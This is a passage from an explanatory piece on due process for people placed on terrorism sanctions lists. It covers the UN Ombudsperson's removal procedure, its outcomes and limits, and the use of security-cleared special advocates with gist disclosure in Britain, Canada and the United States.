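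Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing has come off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the full Security Council. One government can no longer block a removal in the committee by itself. Governments that want to keep an entry against the Ombudsperson's advice have to act, which is the reverse of the incentive on the US watchlist.

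In its first decade, the Ombudsperson's office decided between 80 and 90 petitions, and about seven in ten led to the petitioner's removal from the list. The committee overruled none of the recommendations. Kadi's name came off in October 2012, 11 years after it was added. The removal rate is roughly twice the share of American watchlist complaints that ended in removal or a downgrade, but the comparison is loose because the UN list is tiny and many of its early entries date from the hurried months after September 2001. The Ombudsperson also asks whether the listing is justified today, so a man who left al-Qaeda ten years ago can succeed even if the original entry was correct.

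The office can't force a government to hand over intelligence, so it may have to judge a case on whatever the proposing state chooses to share. Its holders have worked on short consultancy contracts without the protections of a permanent UN post. One of them, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 after criticising the office's lack of institutional independence. The office covers only this list. People under other UN sanctions apply to a "focal point", an office that mostly passes requests along, though the Council strengthened its procedure in 2024.

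Well-connected people can avoid the procedure. In November 2025 the Security Council passed a resolution removing Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's president and a former al-Qaeda commander, from its list. There were obvious diplomatic reasons to do so, but most people on the list don't have his political standing.

### Lawyers who can see the secret evidence

The UN Ombudsperson can tell a petitioner what the case against him is about but often can't show him the evidence. Courts have the same problem, and several countries have tried to solve it by having a lawyer with a security clearance read the secret file and argue for the listed person, who never sees the file.

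Britain introduced "special advocates" in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights objected to deportations on secret evidence. Canada adopted a version in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a system in which only the judge saw the file. In the United States, lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have read classified evidence for many years. The judge in *Latif* mentioned disclosure to cleared counsel as one way for the government to meet its duty, but the government provided unclassified summaries instead.

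A security-cleared lawyer can notice flaws that a judge reading the file alone would probably miss, such as three reports that all come from one informant, or a man in the file who is two inches taller than her client. She has a professional duty to look for such flaws, while a judge who hears only from the government has to imagine the other side's case.

A special advocate usually can't discuss the file with her client once she has read it. Suppose it places him at a meeting in Karachi on 4 March 2015. He may have been in hospital in Leeds that day, with records to prove it, but she can't ask him where he was without revealing what the government knows. She can challenge the quality of the government's evidence but can't easily obtain evidence to rebut it.

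British judges dealt with part of this problem in 2009. Following a ruling from the European court, they held that people under strict anti-terrorism controls must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions, even if disclosure damages security. The government must then disclose the gist of an allegation or drop it. In the example, "you met members of the group in Karachi in early March 2015" might be enough, without revealing who reported it.

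Governments object that a gist can identify a source if only two people attended the meeting it describes, which is a serious problem in some cases. They also object that each extra reader is another possible leak. This objection is weak for the US watchlist because so many people already handle it, though they see the names and not the classified reasons. A few dozen vetted lawyers who read one file at a time in a secure room would add little to that risk. The expense would also be modest at present, because only nine Americans asked for reasons in 22 months, but it would grow quickly if everyone on the watchlist had the same right.

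Cleared counsel therefore works best when the listed person also gets a gist of the secret evidence, and worst when it replaces the gist. It would suit the second stage of American redress, where the government has already admitted that the person is listed and only the evidence remains secret. People who haven't been told they are listed can't instruct any lawyer, cleared or not, so they depend on an auditor happening to select their file.
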